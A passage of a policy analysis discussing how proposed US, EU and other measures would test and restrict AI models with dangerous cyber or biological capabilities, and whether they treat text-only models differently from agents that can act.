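Xinhua reports that the White House framework covers models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, and that developers and officials may read the phrase differently. The standard is also relative, so it rises whenever a better model appears. An open model could match Mythos Preview at hacking and still escape review because Mythos 5 was better by then. A fixed standard, based on what a model can help someone do, would avoid this.

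Testing also has to lead to a decision. In his statement, Amodei sets no threshold and doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If the only consequence were a published score, the rule would inform defenders without restricting anyone. If models that failed couldn't be released, regulators would need enough confidence in the tests to justify withholding a model from every hospital and security team that wanted it.

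Amodei accepts that testing must be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. Otherwise, a Chinese developer might publish a dangerous model a few months after an American developer withheld a similar one. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China also has an interest in preventing them. Xi's emphasis on controllability gives this view some support. A shared test for biological weapons looks much more achievable than one for cyber attacks, since both governments want hacking tools.

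### How the measures treat text-only use

None of these measures exempts a model that runs without tools. Hawley's import ban would apply both to a Chinese chatbot on a disconnected laptop and to a Chinese agent that makes payments. A federal procurement ban would also apply to both, at least within the government. The proposed disclosure rule concerns a model's country of origin, and the American testing framework concerns its hacking ability.

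Two measures come closer to distinguishing text-only use from use that lets a model act. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. This can count against a model with strong agent abilities, but it doesn't guarantee lighter treatment for text-only use. A model above the computing threshold is presumed to be covered either way. The House committees' proposal for critical infrastructure depends on what a system does, so regulators could write it to allow a model that drafts maintenance reports and forbid one that operates valves.
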